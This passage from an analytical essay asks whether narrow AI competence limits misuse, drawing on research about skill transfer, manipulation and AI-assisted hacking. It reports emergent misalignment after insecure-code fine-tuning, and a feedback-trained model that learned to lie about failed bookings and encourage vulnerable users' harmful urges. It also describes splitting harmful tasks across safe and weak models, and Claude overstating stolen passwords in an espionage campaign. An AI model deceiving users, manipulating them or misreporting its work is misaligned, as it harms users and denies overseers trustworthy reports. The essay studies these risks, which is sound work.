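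Comparisons of growth over time have the same problem. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One would expect such similar rates whether security skill came from programming skill or the leading companies trained their models for both.

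### Training in one field and testing in another

A better test is to train a model in only one field and measure how its scores in other fields change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model, only on mathematics problems. They compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

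| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 28.2% | 1.7% |

Both methods made the model far better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved its programming by 11 percentage points, although the model had not practised programming. Imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar division among more than 20 existing models, most of which had not carried their gains in mathematics over to other fields. They also found that imitation changed the models' internal activity and choice of words much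 more than reinforcement learning did, which may be how imitation disrupted existing abilities.

Some of the jump in planning scores may come from learning to give a proper answer, because a base model has learned to continue text but has had little training in answering questions. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, checked for this on a mathematics test with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Before training, only 1.8% of the model's answers had correct reasoning in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20% after training, so most of the gain on that test was real.

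Yin and colleagues also compared training the model on mathematics with training it on conversation, using 5,000 prompts for each. A program checked the mathematics answers, and a second model, trained on human preferences, graded the conversational replies. Training on mathematics raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, and training on conversation raised it to 82.3%. Training on conversation also improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

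The results for conversation were different. On one test of open-ended replies, the model scored 4.3% at the start, 29.9% after mathematics training and 61.2% after conversation training. Using the preference model to grade the mathematics answers added only 4.4 points to the 29.9%, so the subject of the prompts mattered as well as the reward. This suggests that a model trained only on technical subjects would be noticeably weaker at conversation, though still capable of it. But the test is limited as evidence about manipulation, because it measured which replies another AI model preferred, and a reply can be pleasant to read without changing anyone's mind. The section "Whether persuading people requires understanding them" covers direct tests of persuasion.

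Other experiments confirm that transfer depends on which field a model is trained in and which it is tested in. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training Qwen3-4B-Base on any of four fields improved its mathematics by about 20 percentage points, but its scores on logic and puzzles hardly moved unless it was trained on those. *ROSS* (2026) found that training in mathematics improved scores on all its programming and instruction-following tests, while training in programming lowered one mathematics score by 1.77 points and raised two others by 1.61 and 2.70. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) studied a narrower ability, picking the best of several candidate answers. It found that training on mathematics helped with code, but training on code helped only a little with mathematics.

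Transfer between skills does not always follow common-sense ideas of which subjects are related. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), researchers trained agents (models that act over many steps) in one simulated environment and tested them in others. Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared agents for simulated science tasks better than a more realistic household environment did. The amount of information the agent had to track and the complexity of the planning affected transfer most. Programming and cyberattacks have these demands in common.

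Persistence seems to transfer too. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 programming and command-line tasks. Its scores rose on all six outside benchmarks. On a benchmark of very long software projects, it completed 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1, although its training included no tasks that long. On another benchmark, the median failed attempt before training had passed 86% of the tests for the requested changes. The model usually had the knowledge it needed, but it missed a requirement, tested too little or broke something that had worked. Mehta and colleagues concluded that training had mainly taught it "a way of finishing work".

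That experiment stayed within software, so the training and test tasks were fairly similar. In an earlier experiment by the same group, practice on long office tasks, with no software engineering, raised another model's score on a software benchmark from 20.5% to 26.3%. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if such data looks valuable. But the pattern fits the other experiments, and this sort of transfer would help with a 32-step attack.

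All of these experiments have an important limitation as tests of a missing skill, because the models had already been trained on text about mathematics, programming and much else. The narrow training may therefore have drawn out abilities they already had. Mehta and colleagues say their model largely had the knowledge it needed. They also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning often works by making a model reliably produce solutions it could already produce occasionally.

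So a developer who leaves out security exercises but keeps ordinary code and technical writing should expect practice in other fields to improve the model's hacking. These experiments provide much less evidence about what happens when a developer removes all writing about security from the start. "How well models hack when security tasks are left out of their training" presents direct evidence.

### What research on people suggests

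Psychologists have studied transfer in people for more than a century and have mostly found less of it than teachers hoped. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that when people practised tasks such as judging the areas of paper shapes, their improvement carried over only partly to shapes of other sizes and forms. They concluded that practising one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements, an early version of the argument about component skills.

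Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet later reviewed studies of "far transfer", the transfer of skills between fields that have little in common. They looked at whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises improve schoolwork or general reasoning. The apparent benefits were small, and mostly vanished when researchers compared the trained group with people who had spent the same time on another activity.

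Studies of people learning chess are a poor guide to how much transfer to expect in AI. People who take up chess have already spent years developing their general abilities, and a few months of lessons can change those only slightly. Experiments on language models often start with a base model that scores far below what it could, so training can bring out more of its existing ability. Transfer also depends on the training method. Huan and colleagues trained models on the same mathematics problems and got opposite effects on programming, depending on whether the model imitated solutions or found its own.

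The research on humans is more useful as a warning about statistics, because it shows that a strong general factor can exist alongside weak transfer between fields. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and Krakauer notes that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation between them. Yet training someone in one field rarely improves their performance in a distant one.

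### When training changes willingness instead of skill

Training in one field can also make a model behave badly in others without making it more capable. Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known example in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with a vulnerable program and doesn't warn the user. Then they asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

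On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI should dominate humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o almost never did. When the researchers changed the training requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model stayed well behaved, so the vulnerable code alone did not produce the change. Apparently it mattered that the assistant in the original examples was harming someone who trusted it.

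The effect is uneven, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for its causes. It found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The fine-tuning also shifted that activity in similar directions for the training examples and for unrelated questions, which may be why the bad behaviour spreads. The researchers varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example.

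Emergent misalignment raises a model's propensity to cause harm. GPT-4o could already write insecure code and give bad advice, and the fine-tuning made it do so unprompted. The competence limit concerns efficacy, so emergent misalignment doesn't remove it. But many models are safe to release only because they refuse to use skills they have, and for those models a change in willingness can be as dangerous as a new skill.

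## The view that a narrow system can manipulate or hack without understanding its target

A system might be able to manipulate a person or hack a computer without understanding its target. It could try many options, measure the results and keep whatever worked, as someone can open a combination lock by trying every combination without knowing how locks work. If search and feedback can replace understanding, a narrow system could be dangerous in its one domain long before anyone builds a general one.

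### Loopholes and persuasion tools

In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. This includes tax avoidance and exploiting people's mental shortcuts. Schneier expects AI systems to find hacks because they pursue the goal they are given without the context that people take for granted. One programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he rewarded it for not touching its bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors on the back.

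A person would have known that the programmer cared about the furniture. Here the system's ignorance of people made the hack more likely.

A system can exploit programming errors in the same way that the vacuum cleaner exploited a badly chosen reward. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained agents to play old video games by making many slightly altered copies of a neural network and favouring the copies that scored highest. One agent finished the first level of the game Q*bert and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game did not move on to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million points. The researchers did not know why this worked. The agent had learned only from the screen images and the score.

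In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo (2020) applied similar reasoning to influence over people. He imagined systems that analyse audiences, choose what people read, talk to them directly, or coach a human persuader during a conversation. Most of these tools already existed in weak forms. He saw no reason why they could not improve well before artificial general intelligence, because they can learn from millions of conversations and get results much faster than past propagandists.

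Small improvements could matter because they compound as messages spread from person to person. Kokotajlo gives the example of a tool that makes an idea spread at a 10% higher rate. If that advantage applied at every round of sharing, the idea would reach about 2.6 times as many new people in the tenth round (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6). Still, he expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, so that public reasoning would get somewhat worse but not collapse.

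Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in October 2023. He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. He didn't say how or when this would happen. His prediction is also compatible with the view that general ability supplies the missing skill, because a general-purpose model could become superhuman at persuasion before it does at other things. The section "Whether persuading people requires understanding them" covers experiments on how persuasive language models are.

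### Steering people's choices in the laboratory

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested whether a machine could learn to steer people without anyone teaching it psychology. Their method had three steps:

1. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a small neural network to predict each person's next choice from what had happened so far.
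2. They trained a second network by reinforcement learning to steer the first one. It controlled some part of the task, such as when rewards appeared, and received a reward of its own when the simulated person did what the researchers wanted.
3. They let the second network control the task for new human participants.

The second step needed hundreds of thousands of training iterations, which would have been impractical with real people, so the first network took their place.

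In one task, participants made 100 choices between two squares and earned a cent whenever the chosen square paid out. Before each choice, the steering network selected which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square.

It got around this restriction by assigning the other square's rewards mostly when the participant was likely to choose the target and so would not see them. If someone has a 90% chance of choosing the target, a reward on the other square has only a 10% chance of being found. The participant therefore gets the impression that the target is rewarded more often. People chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

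In a second task, participants had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The network controlled only when the rare symbols appeared, and it received no information about how each participant was doing. It placed more rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes.

The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the network determined how much to repay. When the researchers trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first to gain people's trust, then cut repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. They also trained a version to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible.

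| Task | People whose choices trained the first network | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between squares | 484 | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target |
| Pressing or holding back | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with randomly placed symbols |
| Investment game, network maximises its earnings | 232 | 209 | The network earned significantly more than with random repayments |
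| Investment game, network equalises earnings | The same 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was significantly smaller than with random repayments |

The steering depended on an accurate model of the target, because each network learned the weaknesses of one kind of decision-maker. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering network against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns the value of each option from its rewards. That network got the algorithm to choose the target option 73.4% of the time, but its success rate was only 58.1% against the model of human players. The network trained for humans had a success rate of only 55.2% against Q-learning.

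People can also steer choices this way with a psychological hunch. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to test whether psychological principles or quantitative models were better at influencing choices. Participants again made 100 choices between two options with 25 rewards each. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on the idea that people like regularity. The algorithm rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, and interrupted the pattern if the participant tried the other option. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than for any other entry and almost the same as in the neural-network experiment.

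The organisers emphasised a different result in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), which concluded that quantitative models worked best. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, the winning model, CATIE, combined several known tendencies in human choice and beat both psychological intuition and entries based on Q-learning. The two accounts probably describe different parts of the competition, since Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm could react to each choice, whereas CATIE seems to have won among schedules fixed in advance. Either way, the best entries used good ideas about people. Search can apparently find such ideas without a psychologist, but I see no sign in these results that it finds much better ones.

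The stakes in these experiments were tiny. Under the regularity algorithm, participants who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents on average and the others earned 24.6 cents, so following the pattern cost people about three cents. Someone deciding whether to send their savings to a stranger would presumably think harder, and could ask a friend for advice.

People also differ in how easily they can be steered. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, reanalyzed steering in the squares task and the key-pressing task using networks with only four internal units. They found that 36% of people resisted, and that a person's earlier pattern of choices helped predict their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. A manipulator could use such predictions to select victims. The researchers propose using the same models to check records of users' behavior for signs of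 steering.

### Rewards for changing what people want

Recommenders have far more feedback than a laboratory experiment. They can also get a higher reward by changing people's preferences than by satisfying existing ones.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the cooking videos they are shown and 40% of the conspiracy videos, but after watching three conspiracy videos would click on 80% of any further ones. (The numbers are invented.) Over ten recommendations, cooking videos would bring an average of 10 × 0.5 = 5 clicks, and conspiracy videos would bring 3 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.8 = 6.8. A recommender that maximises only the next click would show only cooking videos, while one that maximises total clicks would learn to make the user more interested in conspiracies, although it might hold no information about the user except a record of clicks.

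Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans found this behavior in a simulated news recommender. A Q-learning algorithm learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, which made their later clicks easier to predict. The simulation shows that the incentive can produce this strategy, but the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how people's opinions change.

Evidence from real platforms is less alarming. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Three months may be too short to reverse years of influence, and the usual feeds may not have been trained to maximise long-term engagement the way the simulated one was. But the study is a good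 reason not to assume that a system that holds people's attention also changes their politics.

Language models can learn from user feedback too. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, whose ratings came from other language models. They trained it to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs up and fewer like those that got a thumbs down, then repeated this with new conversations.

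The model soon learned to give harmful replies when they got better ratings. In one setting, it tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed in a way the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim falsely that it had booked the ticket or to discourage the user from travelling. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist for support with urges such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage those urges.

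Real users would not all reward such encouragement, so the researchers also tried making only 2% of the simulated therapy users do so. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior among those users and still gave the others appropriate advice. Positive ratings create an incentive to treat the two groups differently. Suppose that, in an idealised group of 10,000 users, 200 reward harmful advice and 9,800 reward good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 9,800 positive ratings, giving everyone harmful advice earns 200, and matching the advice to the user earns all 10,000. In the experiment, the model identified the users who would reward harmful advice from descriptions of their character and circumstances, and could do so even when they were not described as gullible.

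Standard tests of flattery and toxicity did not reveal the change in the model trained with 2% vulnerable users. Adding safety examples, even up to 75% of the training data, did little to prevent the harm. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

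The experiment's main weakness is that its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that the result matters as long as a small minority of real users would reward harmful replies, which is plausible. For the competence limit, a more important point is that Llama is a general-purpose model already trained on a great deal of text about people. It learned from feedback whom to exploit, but it probably relied on existing knowledge to recognise them. The experiment therefore shows that manipulation can appear without anyone intending it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a system that knows nothing about people could manipulate them.

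Later work suggests the same. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing. OpenAI had a similar problem with real users in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company said that several changes had probably combined to cause this, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sam Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about intentional takeover, according to the summary of his October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

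### Finding software faults by trial and error

Security researchers have used blind search for decades. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of unusual inputs and watches for crashes. It typically starts with a few valid files, changes them at random and runs the target program on each altered copy. Many fuzzers also record which parts of the target each copy reaches, and keep any that reach a new part to alter further.

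To see how much this feedback helps, suppose a program reads a four-byte file and crashes only if all four bytes have particular values. Each byte has 256 possible values, so a fuzzer guessing whole files at random would need an average of 256⁴ attempts, or about 4.3 billion.

Suppose instead that the program checks the bytes one at a time and runs a new piece of code after each correct one, so the fuzzer can keep each correct byte. If it changes one randomly chosen byte to a random value, its chance of getting the next byte right is 1 in 4 × 256, or 1 in 1,024. Getting all four right takes an average of 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 attempts. The feedback makes the search about a million times faster, though the fuzzer still contains no information about what the file means. If the program checks all four bytes at once, the fuzzer can't tell when some of them are right, and it again needs billions of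 attempts.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs fuzzers continuously on widely used open-source software. By May 2025 it had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in about 1,000 projects. People still have to choose what to test and write the code that passes inputs to it. Fuzzers are also best at finding faults with an obvious symptom, such as a crash. A website that shows one customer another customer's records may never crash, so a fuzzer would miss the fault unless someone had written a check for it. Even when a fuzzer does find a crash, turning it into a working exploit takes much more work.

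The US military research agency DARPA tested whether machines could handle more of the process in its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. A hundred teams entered, and the seven systems that reached the final had ten hours, without human help, to find vulnerabilities in software nobody had analysed before, exploit them against the other systems and repair their own copies. The prize for the winning team was $2 million, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*. The leading systems combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a method that treats the input as an unknown and works out mathematically which values would lead the program down a particular path.

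The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams at that year's DEF CON hacker convention and came last. Its developers went on to sell the technology, and the US Defense Department now uses it. In 2021 Schneier guessed that AI systems would routinely beat human teams in less than a decade.

Mayhem is good evidence that a narrow system can find and exploit vulnerabilities without being able to hold a conversation. It is weaker evidence that narrow systems will become dangerous long before general ones. The AI systems that later took over AISI's simulated corporate network were general-purpose models, which could also plan and make sense of an unfamiliar network. The first dangerous ability that narrow search produced was finding vulnerabilities, and an attacker still needed other skills or people to use it.

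### Which real attacks offer enough feedback

Schneier (2021), in *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, says that to invent hacks, an AI system needs a goal, feedback on how well it is doing, and the rules of its environment, which someone has to express in a form a computer can use. Chess meets these conditions, but most human affairs do not, and he considers their ambiguity a near-term defence. He expects tax codes and financial systems to be among the first exceptions.

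Attacks on people and computers vary widely in how well they meet these conditions:

| Attack | Sign of success | Attempts available for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Searching a copy of a program for faults | The program crashes | Millions, on the attacker's own computers |
| Choosing posts to hold people's attention | People keep watching | Millions, for whoever controls the platform |
| Sending phishing messages to many people | Someone clicks | Thousands, unless filters block them |
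| Pretending to be in love to get money | The victim pays, perhaps after months | Few |
| Breaking into one closely watched network | The attacker gains access | Few, because failures can raise an alarm |
| Persuading one official to approve a payment | The official approves it | Perhaps one |

The number of attempts matters because small differences between messages are hard to measure. Suppose 1% of people respond to one fraudulent message and 1.3% respond to another, a relative improvement of 30%. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people who must receive each message is about

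n = 7.84 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.013 × 0.987) / 0.003² ≈ 20,000

A large spam operation could run that test, but someone trying to deceive a particular finance director could not and would need knowledge of people from another source.

One way around this is to practise on simulated people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did. Their steering network achieved 76.4% against simulated players and only slightly less, 70%, against real ones. But both groups did the same task. The researchers warn that such a model may predict people badly in situations unlike those in its training data, and a months-long fraud would contain many of these. Williams and colleagues may have met the same difficulty when they tried training over conversations of up to ten steps. The training was unstable and produced no significant increase in harm compared with training over one or two steps.

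People also chose the goal in the choice experiments and the hacking competition, but a criminal can do that too. The section "The view that attackers and defences matter more than the model's own skills" covers attackers who combine a narrow tool with other systems.

### Whether these systems really lack competence

Dezfouli's steering network could not explain what trust is, but in the investment game it built up people's trust and then exploited it. One could describe this as manipulation without any competence in psychology, or as competence in a very narrow part of psychology, with that competence stored as learned numbers instead of explicit knowledge.

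The second description is better. Predicting people's choices is part of psychology, and the first network did it well enough for the second to exploit its predictions. A steering network's result fell from 73.4% to 58.1% when it faced the wrong kind of player, which is further evidence that success depended on something specific to the target. A fuzzer has less of this competence because it often starts with no information about a program, but it gathers some as it runs.

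This answer defends the competence limit, but if every system that succeeds in manipulating people counts as competent in psychology, then incompetent systems are harmless by definition, and the claim is useless for deciding which systems to release. It needs a measure of competence that evaluators can apply before any harm occurs. They would have to give the system a goal, feedback and many attempts, and see how far it gets. A written exam in psychology or computer security would be a poor measure, because Mayhem and the steering networks would have failed it completely.

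Leaving a subject out of the training text would not have stopped these systems either, because they learned from people's choices and clicks and from software crashes. To limit such a system, a developer would have to restrict what it is rewarded for and how much it can experiment on people or software. Its skills would probably stay narrow. A network that has learned to hide rewards behind one of two squares can't write a phishing letter, and nothing in the experiment suggests that more practice would teach it to.

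## The view that attackers and defences matter more than the model's own skills

An attacker whose AI system can't write a phishing email can get one from a chatbot. Some researchers conclude that testing a single model is a poor way to judge how much harm people can do with it. They argue that harm depends on what the attacker can already do, which other models and tools they can get, and how well the target has protected itself. An attacker may succeed with a weak model if it supplies the one thing they lack, and may still fail with a very skilled model if the target is a well-defended company.

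An attacker can succeed far more often by combining models with different strengths. Suppose an attack has two parts, and one model succeeds at the first part 90% of the time and at the second 5% of the time, while another model does the reverse. With these invented numbers, either model alone completes 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% of attacks. An attacker who gives each part to the better model completes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. An evaluator who tested each model separately on the whole attack would find that both nearly always fail.

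### Combining models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this idea in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using models that are now old. They paired a strong model that refused harmful requests, usually a version of Anthropic's Claude 3, with a weaker open model that would usually comply but often lacked the skill. The strong model did the difficult part of each task, which was harmless, so nobody had to trick it into breaking its rules. The weak model did the easy, harmful part.

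The goal in the first experiment was to produce a working program with a particular vulnerability hidden in it. The researchers created 300 tasks from 100 programming questions, with three possible vulnerabilities for each. Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model, completed none of them alone.

| Weak model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 42.7% |
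| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% |

Jones and colleagues also tested whether dividing the task would help without a second model. Llama 2 70B reached only 3.3%, and Mistral 7B did worse than before, at 17.0%, so the improvement came from the second model. Pairing a weak model with a strong one was not always enough, though, since Llama 2 13B stayed at or below 4% with all three versions of Claude.

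The second experiment used 130 hacking tasks, each requiring a short program. This time the weak model chose harmless, related problems for the strong model to solve, then used the solutions as examples. Mixtral's success rate doubled from 10.8% alone to 21.5% with Claude 3 Opus, but nearly four in five attempts still failed.

In the third experiment, the models wrote tweets meant to lower a user's opinion of a politician. The pair did better than either model alone, and its advantage grew from 5% to 33% when the same tweets had to work on two users at once. GPT-4 played the users, based on the tweet histories of accounts from a Russian disinformation operation. No real person read the tweets, so the result is weak evidence about actual manipulation. GPT-4 also judged whether the programs in the other experiments would work, because expert review of 12,000 outputs would have cost too much.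 It probably made mistakes, but hardly enough to explain a jump from 2% to 43%.

These experiments partly test refusals as a safeguard, because Claude was unwilling to do harmful tasks. The weak models are better evidence on whether limited competence prevents misuse, since they lacked skill and some became much more capable by borrowing it from another model. Jones and colleagues suggest that attackers could also combine models specialised for different fields, which would test the question more directly.

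They also had to assume that the attacker has limits, because someone who can already write a malicious program gains nothing by having a model copy it out. How much a model adds therefore depends on what its user can't do, and testing the model alone can't reveal that.

### People and models that fill each other's gaps

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes several people who used Claude to do things they apparently couldn't do themselves. One sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 but seems to have depended on Claude to build its main parts. North Korean workers with weak English and little programming skill used it to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. A service for romance fraudsters, with more than 10,000 users a month, offered Claude for writing emotionally intelligent messages. In each case people supplied the plan and the deception themselves and used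 the model for technical skill or fluent English.

The same report describes a criminal who used Claude to do much of the work of a team. The criminal stole data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* describes an AI that followed a script, found and exploited vulnerabilities and then analysed what it had obtained. The group relied mostly on ordinary, publicly available security software. Claude also overstated its results, sometimes reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to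 check them. The group broke into only a few of its targets.

These reports cover only users Anthropic caught, and the company can't know how those users would have managed without Claude. But the reports are good evidence that attackers divide work between people and models in very different ways.

By late 2026 attackers no longer needed a leading company's model to carry out AI-assisted cyberattacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in such attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or model access bought from illegal resellers, with software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. The software organises the attack, while the model makes decisions along the way.

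The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. It still described an "uplift in capability", because the combination works faster than people, searches more thoroughly and costs little to run. This uplift is mostly in volume, since the attackers could already do each step but can now do it against far more targets.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the company Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 computers, though some may belong to legitimate testers. The security company Rapid7 found that human operators still drive most of the attacks it tracks and that attackers have been slow to adopt AI agents.

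### Small models with supporting tools

Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, argued in April 2026 that the software and expertise around a model matter more than the model itself. Anthropic had just announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. Fort showed small, cheap models the relevant code from some of Anthropic's best examples and published the results in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*.

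All eight models he tried detected a 17-year-old fault in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens (pieces of words). Results differed sharply on a subtler fault in the related system OpenBSD. One model gave a full explanation of it, while another that had done well on the first fault classed the code as safe.

The models had a large advantage over Mythos Preview because Fort had already isolated the faulty code and explained its purpose. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* criticised the test for giving such detailed context and hints. Fort says the test does not show small models finding and exploiting the faults on their own.

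After publication, a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a fault when he gave it the repaired code. Fort then ran six models three times each on the repaired code. They wrongly reported a fault in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

False alarms matter because serious faults are rare. Suppose that one function in a program of 1,000 functions has a serious fault. A model that always recognises it, but also flags two-thirds of the sound functions, produces

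1 + 999 × 2/3 = 667 warnings

of which one is correct. If it flagged only 5% of the sound functions, there would still be about 51 warnings. (The repaired function closely resembled the faulty one, so the two-thirds rate is probably too high for ordinary code.) Someone has to find the real fault among the warnings, or build software that checks them automatically. A small model is much more useful to an attacker who has such software than to one who doesn't.

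Another security company, Semgrep, tested how well models search for faults in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). Three leading models and two open ones failed to find two of the faults from Anthropic's announcement unless the testers gave them very revealing hints. Recognising a fault in a few lines of code is evidently much easier than finding it in a large program.

In the comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort replied that critics were confusing his small experiment with AISLE's real record. Since mid-2025 the company's system had found more than 180 vulnerabilities that outsiders confirmed, including 15 in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. That record is better evidence than the experiment that good supporting tools can make up for a weaker model. But AISLE used many models, including Anthropic's, and its own specialists built the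 system. It also sells security products, so it benefits if customers believe the system matters more than the model.

The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a second attempt to reproduce Anthropic's results, by Vidoc Security, which used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with a free coding agent. Both are strong models, so the test is better evidence on whether attackers need a restricted model than on whether a small one is enough.

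### Replacing one route with another

An attacker who can't find a vulnerability may be able to deceive an employee instead. A second route can restore much of the chance of success lost to a missing skill, as in the earlier example of a five-step attack.

Large collections of real breaches show that attackers use many routes. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes one every year, and its 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, attackers began 31% of breaches by exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 20% a year earlier, and 13% by using stolen credentials, down from 22%. The combined share hardly changed, rising from 42% to 44%.

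Part of the fall in stolen credentials came from a change in Verizon's categories, so not all of it reflects attackers switching from passwords to vulnerabilities. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon had begun to count pretexting separately. Pretexting means inventing a situation to get someone to hand over information or access, often by phone. It has become a more common way to begin a ransomware attack, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026).

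People were involved in 62% of breaches, up from 60% the year before. This category is broad and includes employees' mistakes, so 62% is not the share of breaches in which attackers deceived someone. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that Britain's NCSC found 88% of incidents at large organisations began by one of four routes. Two of these, phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, don't require a software flaw.

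AI can help with phishing without any knowledge of exploits. In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers. About 12% of those sent generic spam clicked on the link, compared with 54% of those sent emails by human experts and 54% of those sent emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. With about 25 people in each group, the margin of error on a figure of 54% is about 20 percentage points, so the experiment is too small to show that AI was as good as the experts. The gap between 54% and 12% is too large to be chance, but it may be due to the AI emails being personalised.

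Click rates also vary a great deal with the message and the audience. In a test that Reuters ran with Heiding in 2025, about 11% of 108 older volunteers clicked on links in emails that chatbots had helped to write. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in companies' own phishing exercises, the typical success rate is 40% higher for phone calls and text messages than for email. If 5% of employees fell for an email, for example, 7% would fall for a call or text. An attack can still fail after a click if the victim doesn't enter a password or the company blocks the next step.

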